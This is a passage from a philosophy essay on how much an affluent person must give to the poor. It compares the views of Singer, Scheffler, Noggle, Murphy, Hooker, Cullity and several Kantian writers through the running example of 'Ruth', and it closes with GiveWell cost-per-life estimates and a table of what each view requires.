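| 1 | 250 dollars | 49,750 dollars |
| 20 | 5,000 dollars | 45,000 dollars |
| 100 | 25,000 dollars | 25,000 dollars |
| 180 | 45,000 dollars | 5,000 dollars |

Ruth could object that 250 dollars means little to her when she has 50,000 but a lot when she has 5,000, so the later gifts are not small sacrifices. That is true, but this objection would stop her only after she had given away most of her income. If she gave one dollar at a time, it might not stop her even then, since she would hardly notice losing any single dollar.

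Reducing the sacrifice required for each life creates the opposite problem. Suppose a million people need help and Ruth should not have to give more than 5,000 dollars in total. The principle can then require her to spend only half a cent on each person. A principle that weak would let her leave a child to drown rather than spend a penny. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants a moderate duty of beneficence. According to Northwestern University and Carnegie Mellon University's *Limits of Obligation?* (2012), a reading guide to Fishkin's book, the problem arises even on Singer's weaker principle, and Fishkin admits that he has no defensible solution.

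### Extra weight for one's own interests

Samuel Scheffler proposed in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that each person may give her own interests more weight than other people's. She may then do what suits her even when something else would do more good overall, provided that the difference isn't too great. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, restates the proposal with a multiplier, *M*. A person may put her own interests first if

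loss to others ≤ *M* × gain to herself

If *M* is 1, she must count everyone equally. If *M* is 10, she may prefer a benefit to herself over one up to ten times as large for others. She may also choose to make the sacrifice, since the rule permits her to favour herself but does not require it.

Noggle tests this with the example of a man whose lifelong dream is to play the guitar, for which lessons would cost $5,000. Millions of poor people have trachoma, an eye disease that can make them blind, and early treatment costs about $2.

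1. For 5,000 dollars, the man could pay for 2,500 treatments.
2. Playing the guitar matters to him a quarter as much as his own eyesight.
3. So he would be weighing 0.25 of one person's eyesight against the eyesight of 2,500 people.
4. To be allowed the lessons, he needs an *M* of at least 2,500 ÷ 0.25, which is 10,000.

Noggle thinks that a multiplier of 10,000 is far too high. It would allow someone to let a fire destroy a stranger's uninsured $10,000 car rather than spend $1 on a bottle of water to put it out. But with a more reasonable multiplier of 10, the man could spend only $5 on his dream.

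The calculation assumes that every treatment saves one person's sight. If only one patient in fifty would otherwise have gone blind, the 5,000 dollars would save the sight of 50 people, and an *M* of 200 would be enough. That is much lower, but it would still let him refuse to spend a dollar to save a stranger's 200-dollar bicycle, so Noggle's objection still holds.

*Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (Cullity 2009) explains why changing the multiplier doesn't solve the problem. However much weight Ruth is allowed to give her own interests, she must still help when she would lose very little and someone else would otherwise suffer a catastrophe. As long as that is true, she will have to keep helping. Helping 2,500 people costs about 2,500 times as much as helping one, but it also does 2,500 times as much good, so refusing the total is no easier to justify than refusing a single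 treatment.

Noggle mentions the philosopher Tim Mulgan's attempt to keep the extra weight while requiring help in emergencies. On this view, people owe emergency aid to "fellow citizens" of their moral community, and other principles apply to needy people far away. Noggle replies that this distinction is not clear or well motivated enough to justify treating the two groups so differently.

Kagan's main objection is that Scheffler's rule also permits doing harm. Most people think Ruth doesn't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But any multiplier high enough to let her keep the money would also let her kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the rule depends only on how much others lose, not on whether she causes the loss. Scheffler could not add a ban on harming people, since he rejected such restrictions. Someone who believes that negative duties are stricter than duties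 to help can add this ban, but would still have no answer to Noggle.

### A fair share

Singer discusses an argument for a much smaller duty: if everyone in a rich country gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and no one has a reason to give more than others in the same position, so no one has to give more than £5. Singer answers that this conclusion would be true only if everyone else did give £5. Since most people will give nothing, Ruth can prevent more suffering by giving more.

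Murphy rejects this answer in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He proposes a "compliance condition", under which beneficence never requires a person to give more than she would have to if everyone did what they ought to. On Pogge's old figures, a levy of about $550 from someone on Ruth's salary would have been enough to bring everyone above $2 a day. If that were the whole task, Ruth would have to give no more than $550, even if nobody else gave anything.

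According to DiGiovanni, Murphy objects that if Ruth has to make up for people who give nothing, she is penalised for complying with morality. He doesn't object to demanding duties as such. He thinks any moral theory can be extremely demanding in some circumstances. For example, an American with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may have to take whatever job pays best.

Richard Arneson tests Murphy's proposal in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* (2004). He imagines a hundred people drowning while Mel and 99 others stand beside a hundred life preservers, so each bystander's fair share is to throw one. Mel throws hers, but the other 99 don't bother to throw theirs. If her duty ends with her fair share, she may let the remaining 99 people drown.

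Mel has a grievance against the other bystanders, but this doesn't seem a good enough reason to leave. Murphy accepts a result of this kind. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, reports that Murphy discusses a case like that of Megan and Nick and says that Jane may stop after saving one child, even though John refuses to save the other.

Horton thinks Murphy makes this mistake because he treats unfairness as an absolute bar. On Horton's view, making Jane do John's part is unfair, but an unfair burden can be light or heavy. When it is light and a life is at stake, the life easily outweighs the unfairness, so Jane must save the child. When doing more than one's share becomes very burdensome, the unfairness may be a sufficient reason to stop.

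This is a clear improvement, and it gives the right result for Mel, who can throw the next life preserver in a few seconds. It is harder to apply to charity. If Ruth considers the extra cost of each gift separately, the unfairness will always be slight, and she will give away most of her income. If she adds up all the extra gifts, the unfairness will eventually be great enough to let her stop, even if she then meets a child in a pond whom she could save for another 250 dollars.

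### Hooker's limit

Other philosophers limit how much a person must sacrifice, whatever other people do. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, holds that we should follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that such rules would require people to help those in greater need even when the sacrifices add up to a "significant cost". Past that point, people would not have to sacrifice more, even to save lives.

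As Noggle explains, Hooker counts the burden of getting people to accept a rule against that rule. Teaching everyone to give until they were nearly as poor as refugees would be very difficult, and Hooker thinks this burden would outweigh the benefits to people in need.

Singer had considered a similar argument from Urmson and Henry Sidgwick, that people will ignore a moral code that asks too much of them. He replied that how much people will accept depends on what those around them do. Giving away half of one's income sounds absurd where a rich man who gives 5 percent counts as very generous, but it might not in a society that expected everyone to share. He also said that this argument concerns only what we should demand of others, not what we ourselves ought to do.

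Hooker and the later Singer could therefore recommend the same public rule and still disagree about Ruth's duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Singer kept his strong principle when he proposed his public standard of 10 percent. If Ruth gives $5,000 and 10 percent is the best rule to teach, Hooker can say she has done her duty. Singer would have to say she has met a useful public standard but still ought to give more.

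### The goods we help others to have

Cullity tries to find a limit within beneficence itself. His argument starts from duties to help even when nobody's life is at stake. For example, if Ruth could reunite two long-lost sisters by forwarding an email address but can't be bothered, she fails in beneficence.

1. We can be required to help other people obtain goods such as friendship, achievement and enjoyment when it costs us little.
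2. A person's interest in having something can't be what requires us to help her get it if it would be wrong for her to have it.
3. So it isn't wrong for other people to pursue these goods.
4. If it isn't wrong for them, it isn't wrong for us.
5. So beneficence can't require us to give up these goods altogether.

Cullity supports the second step with the example of someone who is cold and would benefit from another person's coat. If it would be wrong for him to take the coat, his interest in having it can't require Ruth to give it to him.

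Cullity concludes that we should judge the sacrifice involved in helping as a whole rather than one small request at a time. Ruth may refuse to do more when her total sacrifice would be so large that other people could be morally required to help her avoid it. On its own, this test might set the limit very low, because Cullity also thinks it can be wrong not to help a stranger who is about to miss her flight. In this article, he doesn't try to say exactly where the limit is.

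Singer could object that it is fine for the sisters to meet only because the email costs nothing. If they had to spend 3,000 dollars on travel, he would say they ought to give the money to Oxfam. Cullity has a good reply, since we seem to have duties to help people enjoy pleasures that cost money. For example, someone who sees the sisters waiting at the wrong gate ought to tell them, even if they paid 3,000 dollars for their tickets.

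Singer could respond by denying that there is any such duty. Cullity accepts that his argument can't refute someone who does this, since it applies only to those who try to derive an extreme duty from our ordinary judgements about helping. The result is still important because it means an extreme duty to the poor would come with much weaker duties to help people in everyday life.

The argument is less helpful for deciding how much Ruth may spend on a permissible good. It suggests that the man in Noggle's example may learn the guitar. But if he could learn it nearly as well in a 500-dollar evening class, he can't easily use the argument to defend spending an extra 4,500 dollars for private lessons.

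Cullity accepts that morality can require great sacrifices. A parent may have to give up much of her own fulfilment for her children, a person may have to keep a promise that has become very burdensome, and a citizen may have to join in a justified war of self-defence. He denies only that a long series of small duties can add up to an extreme one.

### The next drowning child

Noggle's general objection to caps is that anyone who has reached one may ignore the next person in danger. Suppose beneficence can require at most 200,000 dollars from Ruth over her lifetime, and she has given that much. On her way home from posting the last cheque, she comes to the pond where the boy is drowning. Under the cap, she may keep her suit dry and walk on, and she could still describe herself as beneficent.

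Raising the cap to 300,000 dollars would only postpone the problem, because a cap counts what Ruth has already given, and she can still reach it. If she didn't count her past gifts, each new appeal would cost only a little, and Fishkin's problem would return.

Hooker accepts this result. He admits that such a rule can sound mean, and asks how it could ever be permissible to "shut the gates of mercy on mankind". But he sees no other way to stop morality from being outrageously demanding. This is awkward for him, because he defends rule consequentialism partly because it fits our considered moral convictions, and our conviction about the child is among the firmest of these.

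Cullity denies that his own view has this result. In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), he says that Ruth can save the child and deduct the cost of her ruined clothes from next month's donation to Oxfam, so her total sacrifice would stay the same. He adds that she has good reason to make this exchange because it is better to save a life directly than indirectly.

This works only if Ruth still has a donation to make next month. Noggle asks about someone who has already finished, perhaps by giving a large inheritance to UNICEF or by working for Médecins Sans Frontières for twenty years. She has nothing left to deduct the cost from. In another example, a firefighter rescues children from a burning school bus and suffers injuries that permanently deprive her of several of the goods Cullity wants to protect. By Cullity's standard, she seems to have sacrificed more than beneficence could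 require.

Cullity denies that people can give a certain amount over their lives and then have done enough. He thinks Ruth needs a reasonable policy for her spending now, and that a policy of giving nothing after a certain date would be hard to defend. That is plausible for someone with a steady salary. But he also says we should assess a person's sacrifice by its effect on her whole life. Noggle is right that some people could reach the limit on this measure, even if such people are rare.

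### Limits that survive

A defender of caps could apply them only to aid cases and treat nearby rescues as a separate duty. Ruth could stop giving to Oxfam at 200,000 dollars but would still have to save the child. The same distinction could defend Murphy's condition against Arneson's case, because Mel faces a rescue. This seems the best way to keep a fixed cap, but its defender must explain why Ruth may refuse to pay for Amina's operation but must ruin her suit for the boy in the pond. The cap would also not protect Ruth if she lived beside the dangerous river.

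A limit on required sacrifice may not account for all the freedom that people think they have. In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, Pummer considers someone choosing between a career in medicine and one in music. He thinks she may choose music even if medicine would be better both for others and for herself. Since becoming a doctor would not be a sacrifice, she can't defend choosing music as a way to avoid one. Pummer bases the permission on her autonomy. Singer would presumably reject it, but anyone who accepts it needs more than a limit on sacrifice to explain it.

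Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, examined the theories of Scheffler, Hooker, Murphy and others, and concluded that none adequately answers the objection that consequentialism demands too much. Davis (2024) doubts that moral intuitions can support a moderate limit. He thinks this leaves either a demanding duty or a minimal view on which no one has to contribute to aid unless they have voluntarily taken on an obligation to.

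The failure of a particular cap doesn't show that Davis is right, because Cullity's argument still gives people who accept ordinary duties of beneficence a reason to think those duties have some limit. Horton's point about fairness also gives Ruth a reason to resist very large demands that arise only because others give nothing. But neither argument provides a sum at which she can stop, and anyone who wants an exact sum must accept either Hooker's conclusion about the child or a sharp division between rescue and aid. Noggle thinks moderates should give up the exact sum and treat beneficence as an imperfect duty that no one ever finishes.

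## How much to give if beneficence is an imperfect duty

Several critics argue that if beneficence is an imperfect duty, with no exact limit, Ruth can give almost nothing. Murphy objected that "a few minor acts of beneficence from time to time" would fulfil such a duty, Lichtenberg that its latitude excuses people from helping, and Hooker that it doesn't settle how much anyone must sacrifice. Noggle quotes these objections and agrees that a few coins in a Salvation Army bucket at Christmas are not enough, but he denies that an imperfect duty would let someone in Ruth's position stop there.

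The critics are right about Kant's universal law argument. The universal law test rules out a maxim of never helping, but Formosa and Sticker point out in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence* that a maxim of helping others once in one's life would pass, because people in distress would still have some hope of help. Noggle starts instead from Kant's claim that we must make the happiness of others our end, which he develops in his own way rather than as an interpretation of Kant.

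### Other people's welfare as a central project

Noggle first asks what it takes to have an end. In his example, Jane says restoring her old bungalow is one of her important aims. She can skip a good opportunity to work on it without giving up the aim. But if she has plenty of time and money and never spends any on the house, we will eventually stop believing her. There is no exact date at which we should stop, because that depends on how hard her job is, what else she has to pay for and how much she has already done. Deliberately damaging the house, for example by selling its original mouldings for 1,000 dollars she didn't need, would be much stronger evidence against her than failing to spend 1,000 dollars on repairs.

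In the same way, a single refusal doesn't normally show that Ruth lacks the end of helping others, but a long record of refusals can.

Noggle thinks that other people's welfare must be one of Ruth's ultimate ends, meaning ends so central to her life that she would give up almost anything else before giving up one of them. Merely having it as an end is not enough, because ends can be trivial. Noggle sometimes reads the cereal box at breakfast for no further purpose, and if Ruth cared about strangers in that way, the critics would be right.

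A person usually has several ultimate ends and has to divide her money among them. Noggle describes Amy, who says that touring Europe and restoring her 1967 Mustang are equally important to her. She can mean this without spending the same amount on both. But suppose she spends nothing on the car for years while upgrading her travel plans from hostels to fancy hotels and from trains to a rented luxury car. Then she doesn't care about the two equally. If she did, she would have travelled more cheaply and put some of the savings into the car.

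Ruth can therefore keep her music, her friends and her father's company, but she has to look for cheaper ways to enjoy them and give some of the savings to people in need. Her less important ends, such as having a newer car, have a much lower priority, although she may still spend something on them.

### Choosing a sum

This account works well for detecting neglect. If Ruth spends 3,000 dollars a year on music, 4,000 on holidays and 50 on charity, and books a better hotel each time she gets a raise, she is behaving like Amy.

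It is less useful if she is choosing between 4,000 dollars and 8,000. Noggle suggests that for a moderately affluent person, "something like the traditional tithe" might bring her giving into line with what she spends on her other projects, but that depends on how much they cost. A woman who sings in a choir may spend 300 dollars a year on what she loves most, while a colleague with the same salary spends 12,000 on sailing. If giving had to match their other projects, the singer would owe much less than the sailor, although she has more to spare. Noggle can answer that central projects need not receive equal amounts, and that the singer has no other important use for her money. That is fair, but it means the tithe is a sensible guess that doesn't follow from his argument.

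Another difficulty is that, on this account, whether Ruth fulfils her duty depends on her whole record, but she has to decide about one appeal at a time. She can truthfully say of each appeal that refusing it would not prove that she lacks the end of helping others. If she reasons like this every time, she will end up with the record of someone who never had that end. She can avoid this by choosing a policy, such as a monthly payment, and asking whether someone who made other people's welfare a central project would be content with it.

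Noggle's comparison with parents raises a harder problem. He says that a father's concern for his child is an ultimate end, and no such father would let his child go blind to pay for guitar lessons. If Ruth has to care about strangers in the same way, she should cancel her lessons. Noggle can reply that her end is the welfare of people in general, which she can never fully achieve, rather than the welfare of each stranger. He also holds that a person sacrifices an end only if she causes a significant setback to it, so Ruth does not sacrifice anyone's welfare merely by keeping her money. These replies keep the duty moderate, but they depend on the assumption, which Singer would reject, that failing to prevent blindness matters much less than causing it.

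The account does better than a cap when someone has already given a great deal. Noggle imagines Edmund, who wants to climb six tall mountains and has climbed three at considerable sacrifice. Edmund sees a lost necklace in a shallow pond and knows the reward would more than pay for his next expedition. If he won't wade in, he can't still be committed to climbing the rest. Similarly, a woman who has given away a fortune may concentrate on her own projects for a while, but she can't leave a child to drown beside her and still be committed to other people's welfare.

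### True needs

Kant says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:393) that we have to sacrifice only part of our welfare to others. He adds, without explaining why, that a maxim of giving up one's own happiness, one's "true needs", to promote other people's would contradict itself as a universal law. Presumably, if everyone gave up what they truly needed, everyone would need help and no one could provide it.

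How much this limit protects depends on what counts as a true need. Herman counts only what a person must have to go on acting as a rational agent. By that definition, Ruth truly needs food, shelter, health care and probably some companionship, but she could give away a large part of her salary before she lost any of them. Kant's own words suggest a broader definition. He mentions happiness and true needs together, and he says that each person must decide what her true needs are according to her own feelings, so a man could sincerely say that he truly needs a sailing boat.

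Vogt, in *Duties to Others*, notes that Kant never spells out the idea of true needs. She suggests that he leaves the decision to each person out of respect. Someone may be wrong about what she needs, but it might be worse for others to intrude on her decision. This is a good reason for Ruth's neighbours not to inspect her bank statements, but Ruth can still be mistaken, and she needs some way of telling whether she is. Formosa and Sticker do not rely on true needs at all, because they accept the criticism that there is no objective standard for such needs and no clear reason to give them a special status.

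Wilson (2017), in *Balancing commitments*, proposes a standard based on the distinction Kant draws between moral health and moral prosperity when he classifies duties to oneself. Moral health consists of what a person needs to govern herself by reason at all, while moral prosperity includes what helps her do so more effectively. Wilson applies the distinction to other people's interests as well as one's own, which produces a rough order of priority.

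1. What anyone needs for moral health comes before what merely enriches someone's life.
2. If both people's moral health is at stake, an urgent need comes before one that can wait.
3. Numbers alone do not decide. Ruth would not have to sacrifice a relationship at the centre of her life merely because she could save ten strangers by doing so.

By this standard, Ruth doesn't have to neglect her closest friends to help a neighbour improve his Italian. But she should be willing to give up restaurant meals so that a stranger can eat, and to put off an evening course if she can take it later without much loss.

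Wilson's order is more informative than Kant's remark, but the second rule is hard to apply to world poverty. When Ruth is ready to take her course next year, other strangers will be hungry, and she will have the same reason to postpone it. Wilson can say that after enough delay the loss becomes significant and she no longer has to wait, but he doesn't say how much delay is enough. He also largely leaves Ruth to judge which of her interests are central, although he expects her to be sincere and to consider what they cost.

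### Limiting one duty by another

Many Kantians look to the rest of morality for a limit on how much a person must give. In *Kant and Overdemandingness I*, Saunders, Slater and Sticker (2024) explain why by citing a question from Pinheiro Walla: if moral goodness is infinitely precious, how can a person's own happiness, which is merely permitted, ever compete with it? One way to avoid the question is to argue that much of what makes Ruth happy is itself part of her duty.

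Vogt defends a version of this view. She thinks Kant's duties limit one another, and that the most important limit on helping is the duty to develop one's own abilities. That duty covers education, exercise, learning an instrument and training for a profession, and each person may decide what sort of life to prepare for. On her view, a scientist who abandoned her research and spent everything on strangers would be neglecting one duty for the sake of another, not doing more than her duty.

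Vogt gives less weight to the indirect duty to look after one's own welfare. That duty relies on the claim that poverty tempts people to do wrong. This may not be true of everyone, and a woman who was sure that poverty would not corrupt her could doubt that the duty applied to her. Kant also repeats the point among the "casuistical questions", which he did not regard as part of the science of ethics.

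Timmermann, who reads Kant as a rigorist, uses similar considerations to soften a very demanding duty. Saunders and colleagues report that he mentions the indirect duty to preserve one's happiness and Kant's warning against giving so much that one comes to depend on others. He adds that someone who does less than the maximum is not necessarily a bad person, as long as she has not rejected beneficence on principle. This last point may console Ruth, but it is about her character and does not reduce what she ought to give.

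In *The Demandingness of Beneficence and Kant's System of Duties*, Sticker and van Ackeren (2018) argue that other duties do not limit beneficence nearly enough. According to Formosa and Sticker, this objection depends on how strict the other duties are. The duty to develop one's talents and the indirect duty to be happy are too weak to outweigh beneficence when someone's life is at stake. Duties to one's children are strict enough, but they require only a minimum and leave plenty of money for strangers. Sticker and van Ackeren therefore think duties to loved ones are the best candidates for limiting beneficence, but narrow.

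The objection is convincing for someone with a good salary. If Ruth pays 3,000 dollars for violin lessons, she is developing a talent, but she could develop it with a library book and a cheaper teacher. Giving away 15,000 dollars a year would hardly tempt her to steal. Vogt's limit is more plausible for time than for money, since someone who spent every evening volunteering could not learn very much.

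Even where the limit works, it protects the wrong things for some people. Saunders and colleagues point out that a person may not want to develop her talents or spend time with her family. For her, more duties may make life harder. Sticker and van Ackeren also object that this strategy allows people to pursue their own projects only as duties. If Ruth grows tired of the violin, she should be able to give it up without wondering whether this is wrong. Vogt acknowledges that hardly any philosophers today believe in a duty to develop one's non-moral abilities. Those who don't believe in it can't use it to limit what they give.

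### Putting one's own ends first

Sticker later wrote a reply to this objection with Formosa, in which they argue that the duty of beneficence contains its own limit and doesn't need other duties to limit it. They start from Kant's claim at 6:451 that a law requiring benevolence towards everyone must include oneself, because "all others with the exception of myself would not be all". This permits Ruth to be good to herself on condition that she is also good to others, but it doesn't give her a duty to make herself happy. Kant adds that each person is closer to herself than to anyone else, and Formosa and Sticker take this to mean that Ruth may give priority to her own ends.

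On their interpretation, when Ruth goes to a concert, she is pursuing a permissible end of her own, which matters morally for the same reason as other people's ends. She isn't making an exception to the duty of beneficence or performing a different duty. She earns no merit by going, and she may stop going whenever she likes.

At a minimum, Ruth must not be indifferent to others. She has to take their ends into account when she decides what to do, and she has to do something for some of them. Formosa and Sticker insist that in a world with so much unmet need, this involves some real sacrifice. Beyond that minimum, the more she helps, the more virtuous she is, until she would need help herself, but she does nothing wrong by helping less than she could.

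This avoids the complaint that Kant turns every pleasure into a duty, but it rests on a short passage that Vogt finds puzzling. If Ruth counts only as one person among billions, including her makes almost no difference to what she may keep. If she counts for more because she is closest to herself, we need to know how much more, and Kant doesn't say. Scheffler's multiplier raised the same question, and Noggle showed how hard it is to answer.

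The minimum also has a surprising implication in the pond case. Formosa and Sticker imagine a committed humanitarian who is enjoying her first day off from charity work in years and walks past someone in distress in shallow water. They think that she owes us an explanation but may not have done anything wrong, because her record shows that she is not indifferent. They accept this result to keep the duty from taking over people's lives. That is a lot to accept, and Noggle's account doesn't require it. Someone can have an excellent record of giving and still show, by ignoring one easy rescue, that she no longer cares about other people's welfare as she should.

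Saunders and colleagues have a more general worry about relying on latitude. If we say that good judgement will always find a reasonable amount for Ruth to give, her duty can by definition never demand too much. But we would first need to know what makes an amount reasonable.

### Where to send the money

Latitude might let Ruth decide whether to make a particular gift without letting her send it anywhere she likes. Herman's view that discretion exists for the sake of the people one helps lends some support to this. Noggle adds that anyone who really has human welfare as an end must give significant priority to the people in greatest danger. He therefore expects beneficent people to favour organisations that do the most good with what they receive and that balance urgent relief with long-term solutions.

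Joe Horton devised a case that separates the two decisions. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one, or sacrifice your arms to save both. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) sets out two plausible claims about the case.

1. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is such a large sacrifice.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost you no more.

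Horton noticed that these claims seem to have an absurd consequence. Suppose you dislike one of the children and are not going to save both. Of the two remaining options, saving one child is wrong and doing nothing is permissible. So it seems that you ought to let both children die.

Pummer solves the problem by distinguishing what is permissible from what is conditionally permissible, that is, permissible given what you are not going to do. Saving only one child is wrong, because you could have saved both. But if you are not going to save both, you may save one or save neither. This distinction keeps both original claims without implying that a person who would save only one child ought to save none.

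The same reasoning applies to charities. Suppose Ruth has given enough this year and still has 4,500 dollars that she may keep. One charity would use it to save one life, and another would save two. If giving to either would be an equal sacrifice for her, it seems wrong to choose the first, even though she could have kept the money. But if she is determined not to support the second charity, she does not have to keep the money rather than give it to the first.

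In Horton's case, the child you would save alone is also one of the two you could save together, so saving both is worse for neither child. The two charities, however, would save different people, so Ruth needs the further premise that she should save the larger number, which Anscombe denied. The premise is plausible when nothing else distinguishes the people in danger, but Horton's case doesn't prove it.

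The other difference is that giving nothing may not be permissible. If Ruth has given only 50 dollars this year, she has not yet done her duty. If she isn't going to choose the better charity, she ought to give to the less effective one, and it would be wrong to keep the money. So if beneficence is an imperfect duty, only people who have already given enough may take Pummer's "or nothing" option.

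How much the giver sacrifices may also depend on where she gives. If a hospice cared for Ruth's mother, Ruth may want to support it out of gratitude, and giving elsewhere might be a greater sacrifice. This could justify a gift to the hospice, but not giving it everything she sets aside for strangers if another organisation could do far more for them.

### Ruth with 60,000 dollars

Suppose Ruth gets a better job and now has 60,000 dollars a year after tax. She spends it as follows.

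| What she buys | Amount |
|---|---|
| Housing, food, transport, health insurance and a pension | 34,000 dollars |
| Music, visits to her father and time with close friends | 11,000 dollars |
| Restaurant meals, a newer car, better hotels and other comforts | 15,000 dollars |

To compare what she might give with what it could achieve, we need an estimate of the cost of saving a life. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, distinguishes the cost of a treatment, such as malaria medicine for a child, from the cost of a result, such as a life saved. According to the news guide *Want to help save the most lives possible?*, GiveWell estimates that saving one life through its recommended charities costs between $3,500 and $5,500.

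Saving a life costs far more than a dose of medicine because most of the children treated would have survived anyway. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) gives an example from Nigeria, where a 2024 estimate puts the cost of saving a life at about 3,000 dollars. A month's course of preventive malaria medicine costs 1.37 dollars, and the average child receives 4.4 courses in a season, so 3,000 dollars protects about 500 children. About 70 percent of malaria deaths happen during the season of high transmission, and the medicine prevents an estimated 46 percent of those deaths, which suggests that it removes about a third of a child's yearly risk of dying from malaria. The estimate also accounts for how one donation can affect what other funders do.

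These figures are uncertain. GiveWell (2017) says its estimates have many limitations, so it also considers an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence for its programme. Ruth shouldn't switch charities over a 200-dollar difference between estimates, but a tenfold difference would be a good reason to switch.

The next table applies the main views to Ruth's budget.

| View | What Ruth must give each year | Reason |
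|---|---|---|
| Singer's strong principle | At least 45,000 dollars, if she can live on 15,000 | She must stop only when another gift would cost her as much as it relieved |
| Singer's public standard | At least 6,000 dollars | Ten percent is a useful rule to teach, not the limit of her duty |
| Murphy's fair share | About 660 dollars | A levy of 1.1 percent would have been enough on Pogge's old figures |
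| Hooker | No figure | She may stop once her sacrifices add up to a significant cost |
| Cullity | No figure | She may keep enough for goods such as friendship and achievement |
| Rigorist reading of Kant | No figure, but probably more than 15,000 dollars | Only other moral considerations can limit her giving |
| Latitudinal reading of Kant | No figure, but more than a token sum | She may sometimes prefer her own aims |
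| Vogt | No figure | She must leave room to develop her abilities |
| Wilson | No figure, but perhaps most of the last 15,000 dollars | Strangers' basic needs come before her comforts |
| Formosa and Sticker | No figure, but enough to be a real sacrifice | She must not be indifferent, and giving more is more virtuous |
| Noggle | Roughly 6,000 dollars | Her giving should be in line with her other central projects |

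If saving a life costs $3,500 to $5,500, giving $660 a year would save one life every five to eight years. Giving $6,000 a year would save at least one life annually, $15,000 three or four, and $45,000 between eight and thirteen.

Murphy's figure is so low partly because it is based on the cost of raising incomes above two dollars a day, with every rich country contributing. A more ambitious goal would raise the figure. Noggle's view and Singer's public standard both lead to a figure of about 6,000 dollars. If Ruth gave that much, Singer would still think she ought to give more. Noggle would probably think she had made other people's welfare a central project, and he would think the same if she gave 5,500 dollars in a year when her father was ill.

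If Ruth gave 100 dollars and kept the rest of the 15,000 for her own comforts, her choice would be hard to defend on any of these views. Giving 6,000 dollars to an effective malaria charity would be defensible on most of them, though Singer's strong principle and the rigorist reading would still require her to give more, and Wilson would ask her to justify the newer car.
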